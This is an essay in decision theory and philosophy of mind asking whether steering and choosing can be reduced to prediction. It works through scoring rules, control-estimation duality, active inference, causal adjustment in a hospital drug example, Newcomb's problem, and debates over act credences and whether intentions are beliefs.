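Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction and choice, which they call steering, are different kinds of work because they are scored differently. Suppose engineers train several programs to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any program that becomes good at this will predict blue, grey or black rather than plaid, whatever its design, because there is only one sky to predict. Skilled choosers don't become alike in this way, because they may want different outcomes. Two equally able generals on opposite sides of a war each try to make their own side win. If Alice likes pepperoni on her pizza and Bob likes pineapple, ending up with a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob.

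The claim about accuracy applies to predictors who start with the same information. Those who know more should do better. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports that a forecaster who makes the best use of extra information gets a better expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule. No comparable score would lead Alice to prefer pineapple. Still, not everything about choosing is a matter of taste. According to the supplement, people can be taught to drive wherever they want to go.

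The supplement also says that a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows, roughly, that we can describe any efficient agent by a set of beliefs, which we can check for accuracy, and a utility function, which is a free parameter. But the original theorem takes the probabilities of the gambles as given, so we can't use it to infer what an agent believes. We can use Savage's theorem for this, but only with an assumption about utilities that we can't test from choices alone, as the case of Ann and Ben showed. Koch and colleagues likewise warn that observers can confuse a belief that a state is likely with a high utility for what happens in it. To score a chooser's forecasts, we may therefore have to ask the chooser for them.

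Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that real minds have separate parts for predicting and steering. Making good predictions involves choices. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, then change the plan on realising that it needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. Goals can also distort predictions, as when Aesop's fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour. The argument is therefore about what makes predicting and steering good or bad, and it would hold even if a single mechanism did both.

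### Turning a choice into a prediction

A defender of the identity reading can reply that choices can be turned into predictions mathematically. Chen and Waggoner (2017) prove a simple version of this in *Informational Substitutes*. For any decision problem, some forecasting task with a proper scoring rule is worth exactly as much to the chooser.

Suppose a commuter loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet without one. She should carry it if the probability of rain is above 0.25. We could ask her for that probability instead of letting her choose, make the decision that is best for someone with that credence, and score her report by the utility she gets. If her credence is 0.4, any report above 0.25 scores −1, and any lower report has an expected score of 0.4 × −4 = −1.6. She can't do better than to report her actual credence, so this procedure turns her choice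 into a forecast.

But her utilities now serve as the scoring rule. Suppose another commuter hates umbrellas so much that carrying one lowers his utility by 3. Like her, he thinks rain has a probability of 0.4 and gets his best expected score by reporting that honestly, but under his scoring rule he leaves the umbrella at home. The weather can show that their shared forecast was poor, but not that either of them has the wrong scoring rule.

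In a control problem, the task is to steer a system while keeping costs low. In an estimation problem, it is to work out a system's state from noisy measurements. Rudolf Kalman showed in 1960 that the equations for the two problems match when the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Emanuel Todorov's 2008 conference paper, *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, extended the match to many other systems by treating the probability of a measurement as e raised to the power of minus a cost.

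Suppose a boat is drifting towards a fork in a river, and the current is equally likely to take it left or right. The left-hand channel costs the pilot nothing. The right-hand one costs ln 3, or about 1.1. The pilot can change the boat's probability of going left from 0.5 to any number u, but this takes effort, which costs:

u ln(u / 0.5) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u) / 0.5)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. Letting the boat drift has an expected cost of 0.55, and forcing it left takes 0.69 in effort. To find the best u, the pilot multiplies each channel's original probability by e raised to minus its cost. This gives 0.5 × 1 = 1/2 for left and 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6 for right. Dividing each by their sum, 2/3, gives probabilities of 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right, with a total cost of about 0.41.

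Suppose nobody is steering, and an observer who can't see the boat wants to know which way it went. A lamp downstream always stays dark if the boat goes left, and stays dark one time in three if it goes right. The observer sees that the lamp is dark. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the boat went left is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75, which is the same arithmetic the pilot did.

The 1 and the 1/3 come from different sources in the two problems. For the observer, they are facts about a lamp, and the darkness is evidence. The pilot's problem has no lamp, so the pilot's costs supply both numbers, and the calculation proceeds as if a measurement had already come out a certain way. A pilot with a friend to visit on the right-hand channel might have the opposite costs, and would get 0.25 for left on the same river with the same current. An observer who swapped the two numbers for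 the same reason would be making a mistake.

The match also holds only when the penalty for effort takes a particular form. If turning the boat carried a flat penalty of 0.2, the best plan would be to go left for certain, and the sum above would give the wrong answer. Todorov concludes that control is the larger class of problems, and that some control problems have a counterpart in estimation but others may have none. So even if the translation were enough to make some choices predictions, it would not cover all choices.

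### Goals written as expectations

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, treats goals as a kind of belief. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) states that preferred outcomes are prior beliefs. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, present planning as the same inference that governs perception and learning. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), active inference treats the symmetry between beliefs and preferences as part of being an agent.

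Suppose a walker is out in the cold. Her preference for warmth takes the form of an expectation that she will be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. Her ordinary forecasts are that she will be warm with probability 0.8 if she walks to a hut and 0.1 if she stays where she is. Under the theory, if the outcome will be plain to her, she should take the action whose forecast diverges least from the expectation. The divergence, calculated with the same measure as the pilot's effort, is 0.04 for the hut and 1.76 for staying, so she should go to the hut.

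This calculation uses 0.8 and 0.1 as forecasts and 0.9 as a goal, and she has to treat the goal differently from the forecasts. Suppose she learns that the hut is locked and that her chance of getting warm is 0.1 whatever she does. She would have to lower the 0.9 if it were a forecast, but as a goal it can stay the same because she still wants to be warm. Lowering it to 0.1 would mean convincing herself that she didn't want to be warm just because it was unlikely.

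Writing a goal as a probability can also change which action ranks first. If a heated car would certainly make the walker warm, its divergence from the goal of 0.9 is 0.11. This is higher than the hut's, so the theory ranks the hut first, even though she might stay cold there. The theory counts it in the hut's favor that she would learn something by finding out whether it was warm. Raising the goal to 0.99 puts the car first, as usual, with a divergence of 0.01 compared with 0.43 for the hut. But she would raise it because she cares more about warmth, not because she has learned anything about huts or cars.

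Researchers who use these methods say openly where they put the goal. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that active inference needs no explicit reward function because the model itself encodes the rewarding future states. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) compares active inference with a related approach that keeps the model of the world unbiased and adds the goal as a separate set of variables, much like the pilot's imaginary lamp. Active inference instead uses a model biased to predict that the agent will get what it prefers.

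A defender might answer, correctly, that ordinary forecasts also start from priors that no observation dictates, so a freely chosen input doesn't stop something from being a prediction. But evidence usually removes the differences between priors. Two observers who start with different views about the current will come to agree if they watch enough boats, as long as neither began by ruling out the truth. Two pilots who want to reach different channels can watch the same boats and agree about everything the river does, and they will still steer in opposite directions. The translations show that choosing and predicting can use the same arithmetic, which is a good reason not to assume that a brain or a program does them in different ways, but the difference between them remains in the inputs.

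## Predicting what follows an action and predicting what it causes

Someone with the right goal and accurate forecasts can still choose the wrong option if the forecasts are about what usually follows an action rather than what the action causes. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a severe form of a disease and 100 with a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, from 60 to 40 per cent in severe patients and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones.

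| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 die | 12 of 20 die |
| Mild | 1 of 20 dies | 8 of 80 die |
| All | 33 of 100 die | 20 of 100 die |

Treated patients die more often than untreated ones because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Someone who knows only whether a patient took the drug should therefore forecast a 33 per cent chance of death for a treated patient and 20 per cent for an untreated one. These forecasts will stay accurate as long as the doctors keep prescribing the same way.

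But a manager who takes them to show what the drug does will withdraw it. Then 60 severe patients and 10 mild ones will die, or 35 per cent of the 200. If the hospital treated everyone, 40 severe patients and 5 mild ones would die, or 22.5 per cent. The manager has accurate forecasts and wants to save lives, but withdrawing the drug raises deaths from 53 to 70, whereas treating everyone would have lowered them to 45.

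### Seeing and setting

An intervention sets a variable's value instead of observing it. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) illustrates the difference with storks. European regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so counting storks helps predict births, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

Statisticians write P(death | drug) for the probability of death among patients who are seen to take the drug, and P(death | do(drug)) for the probability of death if someone gave it to every patient. Both are averages of the same two death rates, 40 per cent for treated severe patients and 5 per cent for treated mild ones:

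P(death | drug) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

Severe patients make up 80 per cent of those who took the drug but 50 per cent of all patients. Adjusting for severity therefore replaces the weights 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.5. For patients without the drug, the same adjustment changes 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20 to 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35.

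Stith and colleagues list the assumptions behind this method. Each level of severity must include both treated and untreated patients, or there will be no death rate to put into the formula. One patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome. And among equally sick patients, who gets the drug must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it.

Records of this kind cannot confirm the last assumption, however many patients they cover. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the doctors simply gave it to the sturdier patients at each level of severity. With or without the drug, the 80 sturdier severe patients would have died at a rate of 40 per cent and the other 20 at 60 per cent. The 20 sturdier mild patients would have died at 5 per cent and the other 80 at 10 per cent. The hospital's records would be identical to the table above, but 26.5 per cent of patients would die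 whether the hospital treated everyone or no one. A trial that assigned the drug by tossing a coin would show whether it worked, because the death rates in the two groups would be about 22.5 and 35 per cent if it did and about equal if it did not.

This problem arose in practice with zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, studied 2,178 HIV-positive men in the United States, of whom 1,296 started the drug and 750 died. Men who were taking it died at 3.6 times the rate of men who were not. Adjusting for how ill the men were at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. Also adjusting for changes in their health during the study reduced it to 0.7 (confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug appears to have prevented deaths.

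That last step was difficult because of the men's CD4 counts, which measure a type of immune cell. A low count led doctors to start zidovudine, and zidovudine affected later counts. If researchers ignore the later counts, the drug looks deadly because sicker men took it. If they compare only men with equal counts, they may miss any benefit the drug had through changing the count. Hernán and colleagues instead gave more weight to men whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition.

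In the hospital example, a simple version of this method counts each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they had. A treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and a treated mild one as 1/0.2 = 5. The 33 deaths among treated patients then count as 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 45, out of a weighted total of 200, which is 22.5 per cent again. The method still can't adjust for a difference that nobody measured, and Hernán and colleagues say their result depends on an untestable assumption that there was none.

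### Forecasts that stay accurate after doing harm

The manager who withdrew the drug could discover the mistake by checking the forecasts, since 35 per cent of untreated patients would now die instead of 20. But a harmful forecast can also pass such a check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones.

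Suppose radiotherapy raises the chance of surviving six months from 20 to 40 per cent for patients with fast-growing tumours, but leaves it at 60 per cent for those with slow-growing ones. While the centre treated everyone, the model correctly forecast 40 and 60 per cent. Under the new policy, the survival rates are 20 and 60 per cent. The model still ranks the patients correctly, and the gap between the groups has doubled, so it scores better than before on a common test of how well a model separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients.

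Comparing the forecast of 40 per cent with the survival rate of 20 per cent would reveal a problem. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this test can mislead too. In the situation they study, if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed the outcomes, so it did not help them choose treatments. A useful model may well become less accurate. If it predicts that a patient is likely to have a heart attack and doctors prevent the attack, the prediction will look wrong.

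### "Prediction cannot solve causal problems"

Ilya, a commenter on *LINK*, disagreed with LeCun, writing that "Prediction cannot solve causal problems." Another participant, gjm, replied that a good enough predictor might be able to answer "if I do X, what will happen thereafter?" gjm acknowledged that a naive predictor could fail at this. If a gene made people both smoke and get lung cancer, the predictor would infer from someone's decision to smoke that they had the gene and would get cancer. But gjm thought that any predictor worth calling intelligent would let people ask what would happen if they smoked with the genome they actually have.

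Ilya then described a drug whose recipients die more often than other patients, and asked whether it was killing or helping them. Someone thought it would be easy to estimate how likely people are to die if they get the drug. Another participant, apparently gwern, pointed out that if doctors give the drug to the sickest patients, this method will make it look like poison. When the first person blamed biased data, the reply was that nobody had falsified the data or left anything out. A regression on those data would accurately predict what happens to similar patients in future, but not what happens when somebody intervenes.

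A participant called Lumifer asked whether "under intervention" was just another way of saying "conditional on". Ilya replied that if it were, he could make it rain by watering his lawn, since wet grass is evidence of rain. Lumifer objected that the rain comes before the wet grass, so the order of events rules this out. Ilya then gave an example in which the evidence comes first. If his grass is wet now, his neighbour's grass will probably be wet in an hour, because the same rain fell on both lawns, but hosing his own lawn will not wet his neighbour's.

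Much of the disagreement was about the word "prediction". gjm suggested a predictor that simulates many patients with and without the drug, and Ilya answered that such a simulation is a causal model, not a purely predictive one. Lumifer counted anything that makes testable forecasts about the future, including a causal model, as a prediction model. Ilya accepted that one could call his problems "prediction problems", but said that people in machine learning did not use the word that way. The adjusted figure of 22.5 per cent is a prediction in Lumifer's sense but not in Ilya's, and they could agree on that and on how many deaths to expect.

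Some researchers have since adopted the wider usage. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes training a neural network to predict the outcomes of interventions, and *CAFE* (2026) calls a similar task "counterfactual prediction". In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun applies the term "causal world model" to the kind of predictive model he would use to design a chemical compound.

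But the participants also disagreed about substance. Ilya held that nobody can get causal conclusions without causal assumptions, or "no causes in—no causes out". The example of the drug that does nothing shows that he was right. A program given only the hospital's records receives the same input whether the drug works or not, so it must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one. Predicting the records better would not help. gjm's predictor could give the right answer only if it also had other information, such as how the doctors chose their patients or what the drug does in the body.

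A participant who had done machine learning research asked whether an ideal learner might work out causes for itself if it started with every hypothesis a computer could express and gave the simpler ones more weight. Ilya said that it might, though his intuitions about this were poor. If so, the preference for simplicity would serve as a causal assumption.

The same is true of recent neural networks that estimate the effects of interventions. Robertson and colleagues trained theirs on simulated data, including simulated interventions, and report that it can estimate effects accurately without being given the causal relationships between variables. Its causal assumptions come from the simulator. *ACTIVA* (Sauter and Salehkaleybar, 2025) analyses what such a network learns when several causal explanations fit the same data. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the network learns to approximate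 an average of those explanations' answers, weighted by how common each explanation is in the simulator.

Suppose that among the simulated hospitals whose records match the table, the drug works in three-quarters and does nothing in the rest. The network would forecast a death rate of 0.75 × 22.5 + 0.25 × 26.5 = 23.5 per cent if the hospital treats everyone, and about 32.9 per cent if it treats no one. These forecasts are reasonable if you think the drug has a 75 per cent chance of working. But neither is the true death rate in either kind of hospital, and a different simulator would give different figures.

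A correct causal forecast is not enough to determine what to do. One participant argued that "Which drug should we give them to save their lives?" is a decision problem, while "Is the drug killing them or helping them?" is not. Ilya replied that once the model is right, one only has to average over the utilities. That is correct, but people with the same forecast and different utilities can still choose differently, as the two commuters did when rain was forecast.

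### Newcomb's problem

A doctor who knows how ill a patient is does not need to adjust the observed death rates, because at that level of severity they are already lower with the drug. In other cases, the chooser can't find out the fact that matters, and the choice is evidence about it. The best-known example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) presented in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

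A chooser can take an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. Someone has already predicted the choice. They put $1 million in the opaque box if they predicted the chooser would take only that box, and left it empty if they predicted the chooser would take both.

| Option | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
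| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever option people choose. The expected amounts, conditional on each choice, are:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Evidential decision theory ranks options by these conditional expectations, so it recommends taking one box. It would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

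Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the opaque one. If c is the chooser's credence that the opaque box contains the million, taking only that box has an expected value of 1,000,000c. Taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000c + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever c is.

The causal theorist gives the full box the same weight, c, for both options, just as the adjustment for severity assumes the same mix of severe and mild patients for both treatments. The evidential theorist uses 0.99 for one option and 0.01 for the other, much as the unadjusted death rates compared a group with 80 per cent severe patients to a group with 20 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis defined expected utility in the causal way, as an average over hypotheses about how the things the chooser cares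 about depend on the choice. Each hypothesis has the same weight for every option.

But the parallel does not prove that the causal theorist is right about the boxes. The manager's mistake can be seen in the number of deaths, whereas people who take one box usually leave with far more money than people who take both.

### Good news and good results

The claim that a chooser predicts an improvement means different things under the two theories. In evidential decision theory, one option is better than another if learning that you had taken it would be better news. Gallow summarizes this as advice to give yourself good news about the world. Taking one box is better news than taking both by 979,000 dollars. In causal decision theory, the better option is the one that would bring about a better result, and taking both boxes does so by 1,000 dollars. Lewis complained that evidential decision theory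 recommends "managing the news" about things one can't control.

People on opposite sides can agree about every forecast, including that 99 per cent of those who take one box get the million and that taking both always adds 1,000 dollars to what is already there. They disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice. The modest claim that a rational chooser takes an option with the highest expected value fits both theories, but they calculate expected value differently and so recommend opposite actions.

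A causal theorist can also make a choice they think is an improvement and then expect much less money than before. Before deciding, they may think they are equally likely to take one box or both, if a person who is still deliberating can have such credences. They then think there is a 50 per cent chance that the million is there and expect 500,500 dollars on average. Like the man who decided on Aleppo, they get bad news from their decision to take both boxes, and their expectation falls to 11,000 dollars. They still think they are doing the right thing, because taking one box would now be worth only 10,000 dollars.

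Defenders of taking one box ask why people who take both end up poorer if that choice is rational. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. Whether people see a million dollars in the right-hand box or see that it is empty, they get $1,000 more by taking both. Yet almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, while most people who take both get $1,000.

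Schwarz argues that whether people who take one box or people who take both do better depends on what one compares. Among people facing the same two boxes, those who take both do better, but people who tend to take one box face fuller boxes. An engineer designing an agent before the prediction might therefore want it to take only one. Causal theorists can accept this because, before the prediction is made, becoming the sort of person who takes one box *causes* the million to be there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can say that it is rational to cultivate this disposition but irrational to act on it once the boxes are in place.

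That reply is consistent, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks a rational person should end up rich. Nozick noticed that people split almost evenly over the problem, and that many on each side thought the others were being silly. Professional philosophers were still divided in 2020, when a survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* found that 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

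### Learning which world one is in

The LessWrong user shminux (2018) argues in *Decisions are not about changing the world* that people don't improve the world by choosing, because their choices don't change it. On this view, making a decision is the experience of finding out which possible world one lives in. In the post's analogy, people are like passengers in a car who turn a fake steering wheel and watch the landscape go by. This view is close to the version of the identity reading on which a choice is a prediction of what one will do.

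If the predictor in Newcomb's problem never makes a mistake, shminux recognises only two possible worlds, one in which a person takes one box and gets $1 million and another in which they take both and get $1,000. There is no world in which someone takes both and gets the million, so shminux considers the problem trivial. Causal theorists agree that nobody will take both and get the million, but they reply that a person who takes one box would still have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both.

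The main objection is that this view can't tell anyone what to choose, although shminux uses it to assess choices. Someone who finds out that they will take both boxes has learned something true, and as learning this is just as good as finding out that they will take only one. To call taking one box the better *decision*, a person has to compare the two worlds by how much they like them, and the comparison is useful only if it can affect what they do. But if it does affect what they do, they are choosing and not just learning.

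Commenters on the post made a similar point. shminux had described two people who reason identically and must each either cooperate or betray the other, and had written that they would probably be smart enough to cooperate after reading the post. One commenter thought this sounded like a recommendation. shminux replied that what feels like recommending or deciding is only discovering which world is actual. Yet shminux also writes in the post that the view "lets us make better decisions", and admits the irony.

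Another commenter objected that turning a real steering wheel makes the car turn, even if the laws of physics determine which way the driver will turn it, whereas turning a passenger's toy wheel does not. So even if people never have more than one possible future, a decision that causes something still differs from one that merely accompanies it.

The view is also hard to apply in practice because, as a commenter interested in building decision-making programs pointed out, nobody has given a general procedure for listing the possible worlds. If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time, all four combinations of choice and contents are possible, so each needs a probability. If these probabilities are conditional on the choice, the expected amounts are again 990,000 and 11,000 dollars, and the view leads to the same choice as evidential decision theory.

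It can then have the same problem as the hospital manager. shminux imagines a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, and says the analysis would be the same if the desire to smoke caused the cancer directly. shminux concedes that the difference might matter if someone could change the correlation, for example by curing the lesion. A hospital that starts giving a drug to everyone does change the correlation, because taking the drug is then no longer a sign of severe illness.

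## Predicting one's own choice while making it

If a decision is only the discovery of what one will do, as shminux suggests, then a person who is still deciding is like someone waiting for an exam result. They don't know which action they will take, but they can say how likely each one is. These probabilities are their act credences, and deliberation consists in revising them until one is close to 1. On this form of the identity reading, deciding on an action is predicting that one will do it.

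Some philosophers reject this picture because they think deliberating people have no credences about their own acts to revise, or shouldn't have any. Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 1977 that no adequate model of a decision may contain subjective probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defends a similar view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing gives none of their options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that they give their options no probabilities at all.

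### The betting argument

Savage's theorem showed that we can use bets to measure credences. Suppose a bet wins 20 if it rains and loses 30 if it stays dry. For someone whose credence in rain is p, the bet is worth 20p − 30(1 − p) = 50p − 30. They should take it if p is above 0.6 and refuse it if p is below 0.6, so we can learn something about p from their choice.

This method breaks down when the bet is about the chooser's own action. Suppose a woman can spend the evening at a concert or at the cinema, and the concert is worth 10 less to her. Someone offers her a bet that wins 20 if she goes to the concert and loses 30 if she doesn't. She now has four options, with these values compared to going to the cinema without a bet:

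| | Go to the concert | Go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | −10 + 20 = 10 | −30 |
| Refuse the bet | −10 | 0 |

She should take the bet and go to the concert, for a net gain of 10. But her willingness to bet doesn't show that she thought she had a better than 60 per cent chance of going, because all that matters to her is whether the prize is more than 10. She would also accept if she stood to lose 3,000 instead of 30, because she can make sure of winning. And she would refuse a bet with a prize of 5 and a loss of only 1, since 5 doesn't make up for missing the film. Anyone who tried to infer her credence from these answers would conclude that it was above 0.99 and also below 0.17.

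Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's 1926 definition of degrees of belief. For Ramsey, a person's degree of belief is roughly how far they are prepared to act on it, as revealed by their choices among gambles. Liu and Price compare these choices to a bank of switches that the person controls, whose settings reveal what the person thinks about trains or the weather. But a bet on a switch's position just adds a reward for setting it that way. Ramsey seems to have seen this, since he wrote that a person's own possible action is not "an intellectual problem" for them. He thought people could wonder whether they would keep something up in the future, but only by dissociating themselves from their future selves.

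Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the woman is certain she will go to the concert if she takes the bet. Betting on an action isn't the same as deciding to do it. If q is her credence that she would go after taking the bet, then the bet is worth 10q − 30(1 − q) = 40q − 30, and she should refuse it unless q is above 0.75. The size of the possible loss therefore matters again once she has any doubt that she would go. If she has no doubt, she is already making the kind of prediction that the weak thesis rules out.

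Rabinowicz also describes a version of the argument that doesn't need this assumption. The woman may think she will probably go to the cinema until she is offered a bet, and then think she will probably take the bet and go to the concert. The offer has changed the credence it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that she therefore has no betting rate for her own options, but he thinks she still has credences about them. She can have a credence even if offering her a bet would change it.

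Rabinowicz even suggests a bet that would not change the agent's motives. She agrees to trade a ticket that pays 50 if she goes to the concert. The price is fixed, but she doesn't know whether she will have to buy or sell. If her credence in going is 0.3, the ticket is worth 15 to her. At a price of 20, she would lose 5 on average as a buyer and gain 5 as a seller. If she has no idea which side she will be on, and judges the deal by the side that is worse for her, she will accept only a price of 15, and 15/50 gives her credence of 0.3. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant of what they will have to do, so this isn't a practical test, but it shows that a credence about one's own choice can have some connection to betting.

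### Levi's version

Levi uses bets differently, to argue that people should not assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate. Suppose someone offers the woman a ticket that pays 50 if she goes to the cinema, which she prefers anyway. She can pay any price up to 50 without losing money, because she can go to the cinema and collect the 50. If her betting rate is her credence, she must be certain that she will go. But Levi also holds that an action isn't an option for someone who is certain they won't do it. Going to the cinema would then be her only option, and a theory of rational choice would never have any options to rule out.

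Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, the woman might be happy to buy the ticket for 50 and go to the cinema, but not to buy it if she might change her mind about going. Levi answers that she controls both parts, so if she chooses the combination she can be sure of carrying it out. That is reasonable, but then the price she would pay reflects her control over the result, not her opinion about it. Levi agrees that a betting rate found this way doesn't reveal a degree of belief.

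His premise about options is also doubtful. A man on a bridge may be certain that he won't throw his phone into the river. He is certain because he knows what he wants, and if he wanted something else he could throw it. By Schwarz's test, that makes throwing the phone an option.

Levi says that neither he nor Spohn thinks act credences are incoherent in themselves. A person could have them while deliberating, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in that deliberation. The case against them therefore depends on whether they are useless.

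### Are act credences useless?

Spohn has a simple argument that the probabilities of one's own acts are irrelevant to choosing between them. People choose the act they like most, whatever its probability. A student deciding whether to study needs to know how likely they are to pass if they study and if they don't, but not how likely they are to study. James Joyce, who otherwise disagrees with Levi, also thinks it is always a mistake to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it.

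Rabinowicz answers that a prediction of one's own choice can be useless without being harmful. Suppose that at breakfast the woman has good evidence that there is a 30 per cent chance she will go to the concert. If she still remembers the evidence in the evening, and starting to deliberate hasn't cast doubt on it, Rabinowicz sees no reason for her to give up the estimate. It might even save her time, just as someone who is almost sure they won't order an unappealing dish needn't read its description carefully.

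He also points out that act credences help to explain why some decisions are unstable, as when the man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo finds that leaning towards either city counts against going there. If the strong thesis were true, the man couldn't use causal decision theory to evaluate his options. If Death never errs, his credence that Death is in Aleppo must equal his credence that he will go there himself. The strong thesis rules out the second credence and therefore the first, which he needs to calculate what going to either city would be worth.

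Evidential decision theory seems to need act credences too, since textbooks define the probability of B given A as P(A and B) / P(A), which requires a probability for A. Rabinowicz thinks the theory can work without act credences. The woman may think that she has a 90 per cent chance of enjoying the concert if she goes, without any view about how likely she is to go. Ramsey said much the same. Game theorists face a related problem when they assume common knowledge that every player is rational. A player who can work out which moves are irrational then knows that she won't make them, which the weak thesis forbids. Rabinowicz suggests that, for most purposes, each player need only believe that the *others* are rational, that each of them believes the same about everyone else, and so on.

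Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis completely. He argues that if deliberation created gaps in people's credences, such gaps would be everywhere and would cause trouble for the foundations of probability theory. Suppose that in the afternoon a diner thinks there is an even chance he will order red wine with dinner. At seven he starts to deliberate and, according to the thesis, his credence vanishes. Once he has decided, he has a credence again. Under the standard rule for revising credences, they should change in response to evidence, but the diner has no new evidence when his credence vanishes.

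Hájek also imagines someone who reads a detailed description of an anonymous person's situation and forms a credence about what that person will choose. If the reader then learns that they are the person described, it would be odd for the credence to disappear. An onlooker may also have a credence about what the diner will order, and the diner usually knows more about his own inclinations than the onlooker does.

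### Pausing a prediction to make up one's mind

Liu and Price think part of the thesis survives these objections. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they compare deliberation with an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still spinning. For a few seconds the board shows no arrival time, and nobody thinks anything is wrong. Similarly, suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now walking round the garden thinking about it. It would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent sure now. Anyone who takes time to revise an opinion goes through such a gap.

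Unlike Miss Marple, the diner has no new evidence, so Liu and Price add an argument based on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally look out of the window instead of examining your state of mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally answer by considering what is worth doing. You could use somebody else's habits to predict what they will do, but answering from evidence about your own habits would miss the point of the question.

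Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He keeps saying he expects to order it, but then he doesn't. After a week, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. For a guest who is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. Suppose, though, that he had a phone that predicted his order while he was deciding. Liu and Price accept that if we count the phone as part of him, he has an act credence while deliberating. They think much of the dispute is about how to use words such as "credence" and "agent".

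They support a narrower claim than the claim that act credences vanish during deliberation. A guest who has ordered toast on each of the last hundred mornings can know, while reading the menu, that he will probably order it again. But if the owner asks whether he wants toast and he says "probably", she still doesn't know whether to make any, because he has predicted his order, perhaps accurately, but hasn't placed it.

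Liu and Price find the same idea in Joyce, who allows act credences but says that a person who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what they are likely to do. Joyce treats partly formed intentions as a special kind of belief that varies in strength and that people revise as they deliberate. Liu and Price see this as a difference in terminology. But if an intention really is a belief about what one will do, that would substantially support the identity reading.

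### Is an intention a belief?

Elizabeth Anscombe observed in her 1957 book *Intention* that "I am going to fail this exam" can express either an estimate of one's chances or a plan to fail. She held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. Later philosophers tied intention to belief more directly. In 1971 Paul Grice argued that someone who intends to do something must believe they will do it. In his example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said he intended to go if he was free. Gilbert Harman held that an intention includes the belief that it will lead to the action. Velleman treats intentions as expectations that make themselves true, and Kieran Setiya describes them as beliefs that also motivate the person to act.

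These views explain why people can't sensibly intend to have lunch in both Paris and London today, because they can't consistently believe they will do both. They also explain why others can rely on what a person says they intend to do.

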